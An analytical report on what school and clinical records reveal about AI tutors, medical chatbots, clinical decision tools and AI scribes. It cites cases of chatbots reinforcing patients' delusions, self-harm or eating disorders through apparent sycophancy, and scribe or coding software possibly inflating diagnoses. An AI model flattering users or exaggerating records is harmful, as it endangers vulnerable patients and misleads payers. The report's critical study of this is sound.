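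Hausman and colleagues compared students who took AI-compatible introductory courses after ChatGPT's release with students who had taken them earlier. In their second year, the students with AI experience scored 0.9 points higher in AI-compatible courses. They scored 9.2 points lower in AI-incompatible courses, but almost all of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for course characteristics. With full controls, the difference was 0.5 points and not statistically significant. Hausman and colleagues conclude that AI experience undermines basic skills, but their adjusted figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a slight gain.

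### Randomized trials with supervised tests

None of these studies of grades had data on which students used AI in which courses. Trials can control who has access to an assistant and then test everyone without it.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The tutor asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work.

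The outcome was the score on the MAP mathematics test, which the district gives to all pupils three times a year. NWEA, an outside test publisher, sets and scores the test, so neither the pupils' teachers nor the researchers marked it. Assignment to the programme raised scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. The gain was about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, rising to 0.08 in the second year. A gain of 0.08 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

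It is unclear how much of this gain came from the AI. Each hour on the platform was associated with a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations, which falls between the figures earlier research found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor (0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the most efficient classrooms). Although 96% of pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many pupils in the comparison grades also used practice software, so the trial compared one package of remedial work with several others.

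The test was also not fully separate from the programme, because Khan Academy uses each pupil's MAP scores to choose exercises in the four areas of mathematics that MAP covers. Pupils may therefore have improved more on MAP than in mathematics as a whole. Oreopoulos and Low registered Tennessee's annual mathematics test as a second main outcome, and its results, which are not yet available, will help check this.

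Using school records could also have biased this trial's results, because pupils leave remedial sessions when their scores improve. A study of only those still attending would miss the pupils the programme had helped most. Oreopoulos and Low therefore followed every pupil who had entered the sessions, including those who later left. Among the pupils still attending, the treated group had started 0.09 standard deviations behind the comparison group, twice the gap in the full sample.

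Low use was an even bigger problem in two trials of an AI reading tutor. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, studied 174 pupils in an after-school programme in one district and 181 pupils in schools in another. All the pupils had access to the tutor, and the researchers randomly gave some of them a human helper to encourage them. Pupils were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week. Those without a helper averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, and more than a third never used the tutor. Having a helper added between one and four minutes a week.

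Reading scores did not improve in either district. The researchers obtained the scores from the districts' commercial tests (i-Ready in one district, STAR and aimsweb in the other) instead of setting or marking their own. But even perfect tests could not have shown whether the AI tutor teaches reading, because both groups had access to it and neither used it much. Robinson explained in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* that pupils never came close to using it enough to find out. Pupils who used the tutor were already better readers on average, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have made it look effective.

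AI use was far higher in Contractor and Reyes's experiment with undergraduates, who spent up to 35 minutes in a supervised room learning a topic and writing an essay. The researchers wrote the multiple-choice tests themselves. They recruited outside graders with postgraduate degrees to score the essays without knowing which students had been allowed AI, then averaged the graders' scores with those of an AI model. Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first test and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later gain fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Students' ratings of their own knowledge did not change on either occasion.

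The later test is more trustworthy because nobody broke the rules on it. On the first test, a week earlier, students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15.

The essays show most directly that students can produce better coursework without learning more. About 9% of the students who used AI had it do the work for them, according to their chat logs. Their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when both groups wrote on the same topic without AI, the students who had relied on it scored slightly lower. This group was tiny and chose its own way of using AI, so the comparison is only suggestive, but other experiments support it. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI for explanations or guidance instead of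 finished answers, and in four of them this raised later test scores. One of the four was by Bastani and colleagues, who found that high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams without it. Students who used a version that acted as a tutor did not do worse.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations in test scores. These experiments cover very different tools, subjects and pupils, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular assistant would do, though it does make it hard to argue that AI generally prevents learning.

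### When a school record is evidence of learning

Grades for unsupervised coursework measure what a student and an AI assistant can produce together. That may interest an employer who allows AI at work, but it cannot establish what the student has learned. In the Carnegie Mellon trial, early access to an AI tutor raised homework scores without a detectable change in midterm scores. Final course grades share this weakness to the extent that they include coursework, and grading on a curve can also hide a real improvement. Course records are much more useful if the university stores homework and exam marks separately.

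Supervised exams are the best evidence that most institutions already collect. They work well when nobody can use AI during the exam, students who studied with or without the assistant take the same paper, and the marker doesn't know who used it. The paper also needs enough questions on the material that the assistant covered. Comparing exam results across years is riskier, because lecturers write new questions and may adjust the difficulty when results change. An exam some weeks after the AI-assisted study is better than one on the same day, because the aim is to measure what students retain.

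Standardized tests let researchers compare schools and years, but they cover a whole subject, so a few minutes a week with an assistant will hardly change the scores. Researchers therefore need usage logs to tell whether the assistant didn't help or students didn't use it. They also need to know whether the developer designed the practice exercises around the test. If so, a different test of the same subject would be better evidence.

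Some teachers think homework grades are no longer worth keeping. *'Online exams are now a waste of time'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, is abandoning homework grades because students increasingly use AI to cheat. If supervised exams replace them, final grades will better measure what students know, but they will cover fewer skills. Chirikov points out that a timed exam cannot test whether somebody can research a long essay or build a piece of software. Chirikov suggests, among other things, having students justify their choices and answer follow-up questions about their work. If the examiner asks those questions in person and marks the answers separately, the university will have evidence of how well the student understands a project that AI may have helped to write.

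## What do clinical records show about AI advice in health care?

Schools test everybody, but hospitals and clinics record only the people who turn up and what somebody decides to do for them. Most clinical records therefore describe care rather than health. The more an entry depends on somebody's choice as well as the patient's condition, the less we can learn from it about the patient's health.

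Among clinical records, deaths involve the least discretion. A hospital admission requires a doctor's decision, but usually follows serious illness. Laboratory results are also hard to influence once a sample reaches the machine, although they exist only for patients whose clinician ordered a test. Two good doctors may make different decisions about prescriptions and tests for the same patient. A diagnosis is an opinion, so it can change while the patient's health stays the same. Free-text notes involve the most discretion, because clinicians choose both what to mention and how to describe it.

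The records that depend least on anyone's judgment tend to cover the rarest events. In a trial of an AI tool for clinicians in Kenya, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, counted only 31 deaths and hospital admissions among 9,347 patients over two weeks. They cite calculations that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. Diagnoses were far more common but harder to interpret. Clinicians with the AI tool classified 50% of the relevant patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, against 54% for clinicians without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had identified some of these patients as already having diabetes, in which case their classification changed but their health did not.

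### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

Prescriptions and test orders are common enough to study in a single hospital. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied them at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, where patients book specialists directly and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. For a month in summer 2025, some patients who booked online received a link to a medical chatbot, on average about a day before their visit. They could use the chatbot to describe their symptoms and ask questions.

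The researchers first randomly assigned 117 of the hospital's 179 participating doctors to a group whose patients might be offered the chatbot, and the other 62 to a group whose patients would never be offered it. For each appointment with one of the 117 doctors, they then randomized whether the patient got the link. Comparing the 5,828 completed visits with the offer to the 5,838 without it gives the effect of the offer among patients of the same doctors.

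The researchers used the other 62 doctors as a check. A doctor who meets many chatbot users might start prescribing less to everyone, including patients without the link, which would hide part of the chatbot's effect. If so, patients without the link should have received fewer prescriptions than the patients of the 62 doctors, who had 6,010 visits. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

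The table shows the main results, in percentage points. The last column estimates the effect on patients who actually used the chatbot.

| Recorded outcome | Share of all visits | Effect of the offer | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −26.7 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | 18% | −2.2 | −12.9 |
| Antibiotics prescribed | 13% | −1.5 | −8.9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16.1 |
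| Return to the same hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7.0 |

All these effects are statistically significant at the 5% level except the fall in return visits, which is only marginally significant. That fall is no longer even marginally significant when the researchers account for similarities between visits to the same doctor, or when they count only each patient's first visit.

### From the offer to use

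The effect of the offer is the intention-to-treat effect, and it is small partly because most patients ignored the link. By joining the usage logs to hospital records, Chen and colleagues found that patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. The effect of use follows from the same kind of division as in Contractor and Reyes's experiment:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ (share who used it with the offer − share who used it without)

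For prescriptions, this gives −4.6 ÷ (0.171 − 0), or about −27 percentage points.

The division again assumes that the offer made no difference to the 83% of patients who never opened the chatbot. That may not be quite true, because the hospital also sent a message encouraging patients to use the tool, and some who ignored the link may still have prepared questions for the doctor or asked a different chatbot. If the message alone lowered prescribing by 1 point among these non-users, they would account for 0.83 points of the total effect, and the effect of using the chatbot would be (4.6 − 0.83) ÷ 0.17, or about 22 points.

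The zero in the formula refers only to the hospital's chatbot, which patients without the link could not use. They could still use other chatbots, and their doctors guessed that about 16% of these patients had consulted some AI tool before the visit. The trial therefore measures what the hospital's chatbot added to whatever patients were already doing, not the difference between AI and no AI.

An effect of 27 points is surprisingly large. If users would otherwise have received prescriptions at the average rate, the chatbot cut that rate from 87% to about 60%, even though more than four in five conversations were just one message and one reply. The 4.6-point effect of the offer is more trustworthy because it relies on random assignment, not on assumptions about non-users. It is also more useful to a hospital deciding whether to send out links. The 27-point effect applies only to the kind of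 patient who used the chatbot, and users were more often young, male and employed than non-users.

### Did the patients gain?

The conversation logs help explain why prescriptions and tests moved in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,192 exchanges. When the chatbot mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time. It attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It usually raised these subjects itself. Medication came up in 59% of its replies but only 11% of patients' messages.

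Patients apparently brought this advice to their appointments. Among doctors who said that patients' outside medical knowledge was very helpful, the offer reduced prescriptions by about 10 points and increased testing by about 9. Among the other doctors, the changes were 3.5 points and less than 1. Because the increase in testing was concentrated among doctors who welcomed such knowledge, they were probably not ordering extra tests to protect themselves against better-informed patients.

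Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's advice to legal caution. A developer may be blamed if its chatbot recommends a harmful drug, but other people pay for an unnecessary test. The researchers gave the patients' opening messages to six other models, each of which recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the times it mentioned them. For medicines, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%. The researchers argue that the figure for medicines would not vary so much if the models were simply reporting the medical evidence. The models might also differ in how accurately they report that evidence, so the variation does not prove the legal explanation. The results do suggest that other chatbots would also push patients towards testing.

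The chatbot steered patients away from medicines and towards tests, and the hospital then recorded fewer prescriptions and more tests. The records confirm that the advice influenced the visits, but they do not establish whether the patients were better off, and Chen and colleagues decline to say. A higher exam mark is better than a lower one, but fewer prescriptions are not necessarily better than more.

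There is a reasonable case that the decline in prescriptions was good for patients. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, and part of the decline was in antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. The offer of the chatbot reduced antibiotic prescribing by about 2 points among doctors who had prescribed antibiotics more than was typical in their department, and hardly at all among the rest. If those doctors had been overprescribing, the chatbot may have spared their patients unnecessary drugs. However, some of them may have had sicker patients, and the researchers did not assess whether patients needed the drugs they were no longer prescribed. Extra tests may catch an illness early or find nothing. Total spending did not change significantly.

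The fall in return visits is just as ambiguous. Some patients may have recovered sooner, but others may have felt less need to return or gone to another hospital, whose records the study did not include. Fewer trips are a benefit in themselves for rural patients who live far away, provided they did not need the care. Similarly, the extra emergency visits in Oregon did not establish that patients' health had worsened. To measure health, researchers would need to examine both groups on the same date, whether or not the patients chose to return.

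Among survey respondents, about 83% of those offered the chatbot were very satisfied with their visit, compared with about 86% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Those offered the chatbot were less likely to say they would follow the doctor's advice fully, by a statistically significant 4 percentage points. Yet the hospital's records showed no significant difference in whether patients bought their prescribed medicines or completed their tests. Here the records are a useful check on what patients said they intended, although a record of a purchase does not show that the patient took the medicine.

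These survey results are weak evidence because only 13% of patients responded, and the response rate was lower among those offered the chatbot. Of the chatbot users who responded, 84% rated it very helpful. A developer with only those ratings would have called the trial a success without knowing that the chatbot had changed what doctors prescribed.

### Treatment failure in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu and colleagues tried to measure health more directly, working with Penda Health, a private company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in medicine, provide most of the care there. The AI tool reads what an officer types into the patient's record and responds with a green, yellow or red signal and suggestions about diagnosis and treatment. Patients never see the tool, so their reviews cannot be influenced by flattery from it.

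The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to the tool, while 51 worked without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 to find these events. Neither the patients nor the callers knew whether the officer had used AI. Two doctors from an independent panel of six then reviewed each reported event without knowing the officer's group, and a third decided if they could not agree. This produced a third-party record but not an administrative one. It relies on patients' accounts, though the patients described events in their own lives instead of judging the AI.

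The phone calls also covered patients who got worse and went to another company's clinic, which Penda's records would not show. The researchers still lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, about 1% of patients. Only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so even small losses could matter if the missing patients were unusually ill.

Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the comparison group, whose clinical officers worked without AI (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference was not statistically significant.

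Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the two comparisons point in opposite directions, but a likely reason is that the share of patients seen by an officer with AI varied widely between clinics. The trial randomly assigned officers, not patients, to the groups. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients saw an officer with AI, the AI group can look worse overall even if AI helps at every clinic. The invented figures below show how.

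| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it mostly compares officers who worked at the same clinic. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are not 14 independent confirmations.

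The trial was too small to establish whether the tool prevents treatment failures, so it does not show that the tool has no effect. The researchers had planned for enough patients to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. They estimated about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A tool that prevented 5 failures per 1,000 visits at 4 cents per visit would be well worth having.

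### Better notes and better care

The officers' notes improved much more clearly than the patients' outcomes. Expert reviewers assessed 2,000 visits in the same trial, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. NIHR Birmingham BRC announced the results under a favourable title, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), but acknowledged that short-term patient outcomes had not changed significantly.

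The ratings could reflect better decisions. Agweyu and colleagues say an almost identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment in an earlier study of 39,849 visits at Penda's clinics (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, 2025). Better care might still have little effect on outcomes within 14 days, because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway. Some benefits, such as those of treating high blood pressure, take years to appear.

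The other possibility is that AI improved the notes more than the care. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so reviewers may have been rating text that the AI had partly written. More specific checks of treatment give this explanation some support. Among patients with a fever, 42% of the AI group and 46% of the other group received correct antibiotic treatment, which could mean no antibiotics. Treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure did not differ significantly either. But these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients and could have missed a real improvement. Care did change in at least one respect, since antibiotic spending per patient was about 15 cents lower with AI.

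Officers also often disregarded some or all of the tool's advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts, the most serious kind, and judged about 92% of them to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in fewer than 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. Even good advice may do little to change patients' outcomes if clinicians follow only part of it.

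*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, separates the quality of the notes from the quality of the care more directly. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model, so the researchers had a plan with AI and one without it for the same patient. Doctors at the clinics, who examined and treated these patients themselves, assessed the plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors separately reviewed some of the written notes, also without knowing which involved AI.

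The academic reviewers, who rated the notes, preferred the plans made with AI. The health workers were very satisfied with the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of their patients, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials. These three measures would all have suggested that the tool was making a difference, but the doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

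Abaluck and colleagues also examined laboratory test results, which the Chinese study did not. With AI, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that did. They did not detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested. An extra test that finds nothing may reassure somebody, but a count of tests ordered does not distinguish it from one that finds an infection.

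Two clinics are a small sample, and the doctors on site could have been wrong about some patients. Still, those doctors had information that the academic reviewers lacked. A high rating for a note that AI helped write is weak evidence that the patient received better care. The same concern applies to software that drafts whole notes or suggests billing codes.

### Searching psychiatric notes for chatbots

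In the Kenyan and Nigerian studies, the researchers knew when clinicians had access to AI. But most people who consult a chatbot about their health do so privately, and their medical records mention it only if it comes up in conversation. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* describes a search for such mentions in the records of the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants.

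The researchers searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently, resolved their disagreements by discussion, and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Thirty-two patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their illness or feel less lonely.

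Such a search can show that clinicians are encountering a problem and what forms it takes. Free text works well for this because no hospital had a diagnostic code for delusions that a chatbot encouraged. The cases are also consistent with experiments on sycophancy, since a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may well agree with a deluded one.

But the search cannot show how common the harm is. A case appears only if the patient mentions the chatbot or the clinician asks about it, the clinician decides to record it, and the note contains one of the search terms. Very few cases are likely to meet all these conditions. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. Those surveys covered the general public in Germany and Britain and chatbot users in the United States, so they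 are only a rough guide to Danish patients. Still, if a quarter of the 53,974 patients had used chatbots this way, the search would have found fewer than 1% of those users.

For the same reason, the 38 harmful and 32 constructive cases do not measure the balance of harm and benefit. A psychiatrist has good reason to record that a chatbot encouraged a patient to stop eating, but little reason to record that it helped another patient fall asleep. People who felt better after using a chatbot and never sought treatment would not be in the records.

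The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over time, which could reflect more chatbot use, more harm or more attentive staff. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, says greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase. He also calls the identified cases "the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible for chatbot use in general, but some of these patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot, so 38 is not a firm minimum for the number of people harmed.

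Cause and effect are hard to separate even in a well-documented case. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and spend half the night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use can be a symptom of the illness as well as a cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several influences and not the main cause. Østergaard acknowledges that the Danish study does not prove causation, but considers the evidence strong enough to urge caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That advice is sensible because a worsening delusion can be serious, but the notes alone don't show how large the risk is for these patients.

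Clinicians could make future notes more informative by asking every patient about chatbots. The case report recommends asking which models patients use, how often, for what purpose and with what effect on their work and relationships. Patients may still leave out the most important part, because *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of chatbot use in psychiatry, notes that some disclose using a chatbot but not what they told it. If clinicians asked everyone the same questions at the first appointment, researchers could compare how many users and non-users later needed hospital care. The groups would differ in other ways, and heavy use might still be an early symptom, but researchers would at least know how many patients had used a chatbot without coming to harm.

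## What is a record worth when AI helps to write it?

Some doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit, often through a phone, and drafts the note for the medical record. The doctor then edits and signs it. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

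In the Penda trial, better notes were hard to distinguish from better care. AI scribes create the same problem in billing data, because American insurers pay according to codes that come from the notes.

### From the conversation to the insurance claim

Suppose a man with diabetes sees his doctor for a check-up and mentions that he has been tired. His visit becomes data in four steps.

1. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, describe a scribe called Abridge, which had a word error rate of about 13% in its developer's tests but caught 97% of medical terms.
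2. A language model turns the transcript into a structured note. Abridge also draws on earlier notes and existing diagnoses, so a draft could include a condition that nobody discussed. Doctors can correct the draft, but those who accepted Abridge's text left 83% of it unchanged on average.
3. A human coder or another program turns the note into codes. Some codes record diagnoses, and another grades the visit from level 1 to level 5 by its length or the complexity of the doctor's decisions. If the note lists the causes of tiredness that the doctor considered, it may support level 4 instead of level 3.
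4. The clinic sends the codes to the insurer, which pays more for a higher level. For a hospital stay, one additional diagnosis can move the whole admission into a more expensive category.

When software drafts the note or picks the codes, its wording can change the data without any change in the man's care.

Notes can also make similar patients look different. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. AI-drafted notes averaged 13,629 characters, against 7,932 for notes written without a scribe in the same period. The researchers used a language model to rate the psychiatric symptoms described in each note, and the AI-drafted notes scored higher in all six areas. Yet the patients' own scores on a depression questionnaire averaged 1.2 out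 of 27 in both groups. The questionnaire does not cover every symptom, but a researcher who relied on the notes could easily have concluded that patients whose doctors used scribes were in worse health.

Doctors entered a depression code at 9% of visits with an AI scribe and 12% of visits without one, even though the notes written with a scribe were longer. After adjustment for earlier depression and other differences, the odds of a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a psychiatric referral were 17% lower with the AI scribe. A scribe does not automatically add diagnoses, so researchers have to check the direction of its effect for each condition.

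### Higher billing with scribes

Doctors do seem to bill more in total after adopting an AI scribe. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,202,734 outpatient visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 698 of whom adopted a scribe between 2023 and 2025. They used difference-in-differences to compare these doctors with the rest, and measured billing in relative value units, the points that American insurers assign to each medical service to set its price.

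Doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week and saw 0.80 more patients. The extra units were worth about $3,044 a year per doctor at the rates of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. In percentages, UCSF reports increases of 5.8% in units and 2.8% in visits. Since weekly units are the number of visits multiplied by the units per visit, units per visit must have risen by about 2.9%:

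1.058 ≈ 1.028 × 1.029

Roughly half of the gain therefore came from seeing more patients and half from billing more for each visit. The extra visits are additional care. The higher billing per visit could reflect more care, a more accurate description of the same care, or exaggeration, and Holmgren and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. The doctors also chose whether and when to adopt a scribe, so those who expected to benefit most may have adopted one earlier.

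Insurers did not refuse more claims from the doctors with AI scribes. UCSF presents this as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards. It is weak evidence about care, because insurers check whether the note supports the billing code, and the scribe drafted the note. A count of refused claims may also miss cases where insurers pay less. Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* (2026) reports that many insurers now pay for unusual level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower.

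Aslim and colleagues found a much larger effect at another academic network, where access to Abridge raised doctors' monthly billed work by about 20%. Doctors had five or six more visits a month and about three more at level 4 or 5. The researchers argue that the shift to higher levels reflects care doctors actually delivered, because the scribe captures each visit more completely. But a fuller note could also be a longer description of the same care.

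*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the analytics company Trilliant Health, looks at *coding intensity*, meaning how complex a provider's codes make its patients or visits appear. Trilliant chose six health systems that had publicly announced that they used AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits coded at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones.

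Much of this increase may have nothing to do with AI. The study has no comparison group, and adoption of scribes accelerated only late in the period. New rules in 2021 also changed how doctors choose a level. Trilliant's earlier research found that level 4 visits by existing patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% in physician offices generally between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point increase is close to the smallest increases at the six health systems.

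### Anaemia after childbirth

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) compares diagnosis codes with treatment in hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. The analysis is by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers. It focuses on anaemia caused by heavy bleeding around childbirth, which doctors often treat with a blood transfusion. The table shows percentages of maternity admissions for hospitals where the coded rate of this anaemia grew by more than 30% and for all the others.

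| Hospitals | Coded anaemia, spring 2022 | Coded anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth above 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The hospitals differ in coding growth partly because the researchers sorted them by it, so the transfusions are more informative. In 2022 the high-growth hospitals gave about one transfusion for every five coded cases, compared with about one for every twenty of the cases they added later. The added patients therefore either had milder anaemia or did not have it.

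Mild anaemia is a real condition, and Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association points out in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often treat it with iron or simply monitor the patient. The high-growth hospitals also started at half the rate of the others, so they may have been missing real cases. Catching up with the others would explain a rise from 4% to about 8%, but not to 12.3%, unless the other hospitals are still missing cases.

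One insurer went further and audited patients' charts at a hospital system where the coded rate of anaemia in maternity admissions had jumped from 2.9% to 23.5%. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. The insurer used its own obstetrician, the hospital system was an extreme case, and Wennberg and colleagues do not report how many charts were audited. If almost a fifth of the coded patients did have anaemia, the true rate could have been nearly 4.7%, so the hospital system may have missed some cases before the jump and added many false ones after it.

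AI's role is less certain than the gap between codes and transfusions. Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used AI for these codes, and inferred its influence from the timing and from companies' press releases. Emerson (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* that a newer analysis by the association attributes $942 million in added costs through 2025 to AI-assisted coding. Any such estimate depends on how much of the rise in coding would have happened without AI.

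### Better records or exaggerated ones?

Hospitals reject the insurers' interpretation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that claims that AI has inflated coding are unsubstantiated. It attributes higher coding to an older and sicker population, new coding rules and simpler care moving out of hospitals, and it says that AI makes codes more accurate. An ageing population may explain some of the national trend, but it cannot explain why coded anaemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals within three years.

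A better explanation for the hospitals is that earlier notes left out conditions that patients had or work that doctors did, so visits were undercoded. Stack takes this view, and Trilliant considers it likely. Advisory Board quotes a medical executive who says that exhausted doctors often document only enough for a level 3 visit, even when they have done level 4 or 5 work. Trilliant adds that fraud is unlikely, because it would require a conspiracy among software companies or unrelated health systems. But codes can be wrong without fraud. If many hospitals buy software that suggests diagnoses too readily, their codes will drift upwards together.

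Almost everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Hospitals earn more from higher codes, and many doctors' bonuses depend on the units they bill. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider. Insurers usually pay these bills, but in Medicare Advantage they benefit from more recorded illness, because the government pays private plans more for members who have it. The hospital association cites an official estimate that upcoding, or exaggerated coding, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to those plans. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) points out that software companies also sell their scribes partly on the promise of higher revenue.

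Investors, insurers and providers agree in private that AI scribes increase coding intensity, according to Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, quoted by Advisory Board. The remaining disagreement is about whether the new codes are accurate, and researchers can test that.

| Check | What undercoding in the past predicts | What exaggeration now predicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
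| Treatment | Newly coded patients receive suitable treatment, such as iron | Their treatment resembles that of patients without the condition | Mild cases may need only monitoring |
| Laboratory values | Many patients met the criteria before, but hospitals did not code them | Many newly coded patients do not meet the criteria | Only tested patients have results |
| Blinded chart review | Reviewers find uncoded cases in old charts | Reviewers reject many of the new codes | A persuasive AI-drafted note may mislead reviewers |

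Blood tests are the most promising check for anaemia. Researchers could apply one definition to every maternity patient's haemoglobin results, before and after a hospital adopted AI. If 12% of patients met the definition all along and the hospital used to code only 4%, the new codes correct earlier undercoding. If only 4% ever met it, most of the new codes are false. Insurance claims do not normally contain test results, so insurers would need the hospitals' cooperation.

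Chart reviewers should not know whether AI drafted a note, but the Nigerian study suggests that blinding alone is not enough. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing random samples of signed notes with the audio recordings. Some scribes may not store recordings, though, and the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps them for only 30 days, so reviewers there would have to act quickly.

### Time logs and doctors' own reports

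The usual argument for AI scribes is that they save doctors time and reduce burnout. Doctors can report both in a survey, but the electronic record system also logs how long they spend writing notes. The scribe does not write this log, so the wording of its notes cannot affect the measured time.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared logs with surveys in a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. For two months, 238 doctors worked with a scribe called Nabla, with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or without a scribe. According to the logs, Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. Yet doctors' scores on a survey of burnout and working conditions improved almost equally, by 2.7 points with Nabla and 2.8 with DAX on a scale from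 10 to 50.

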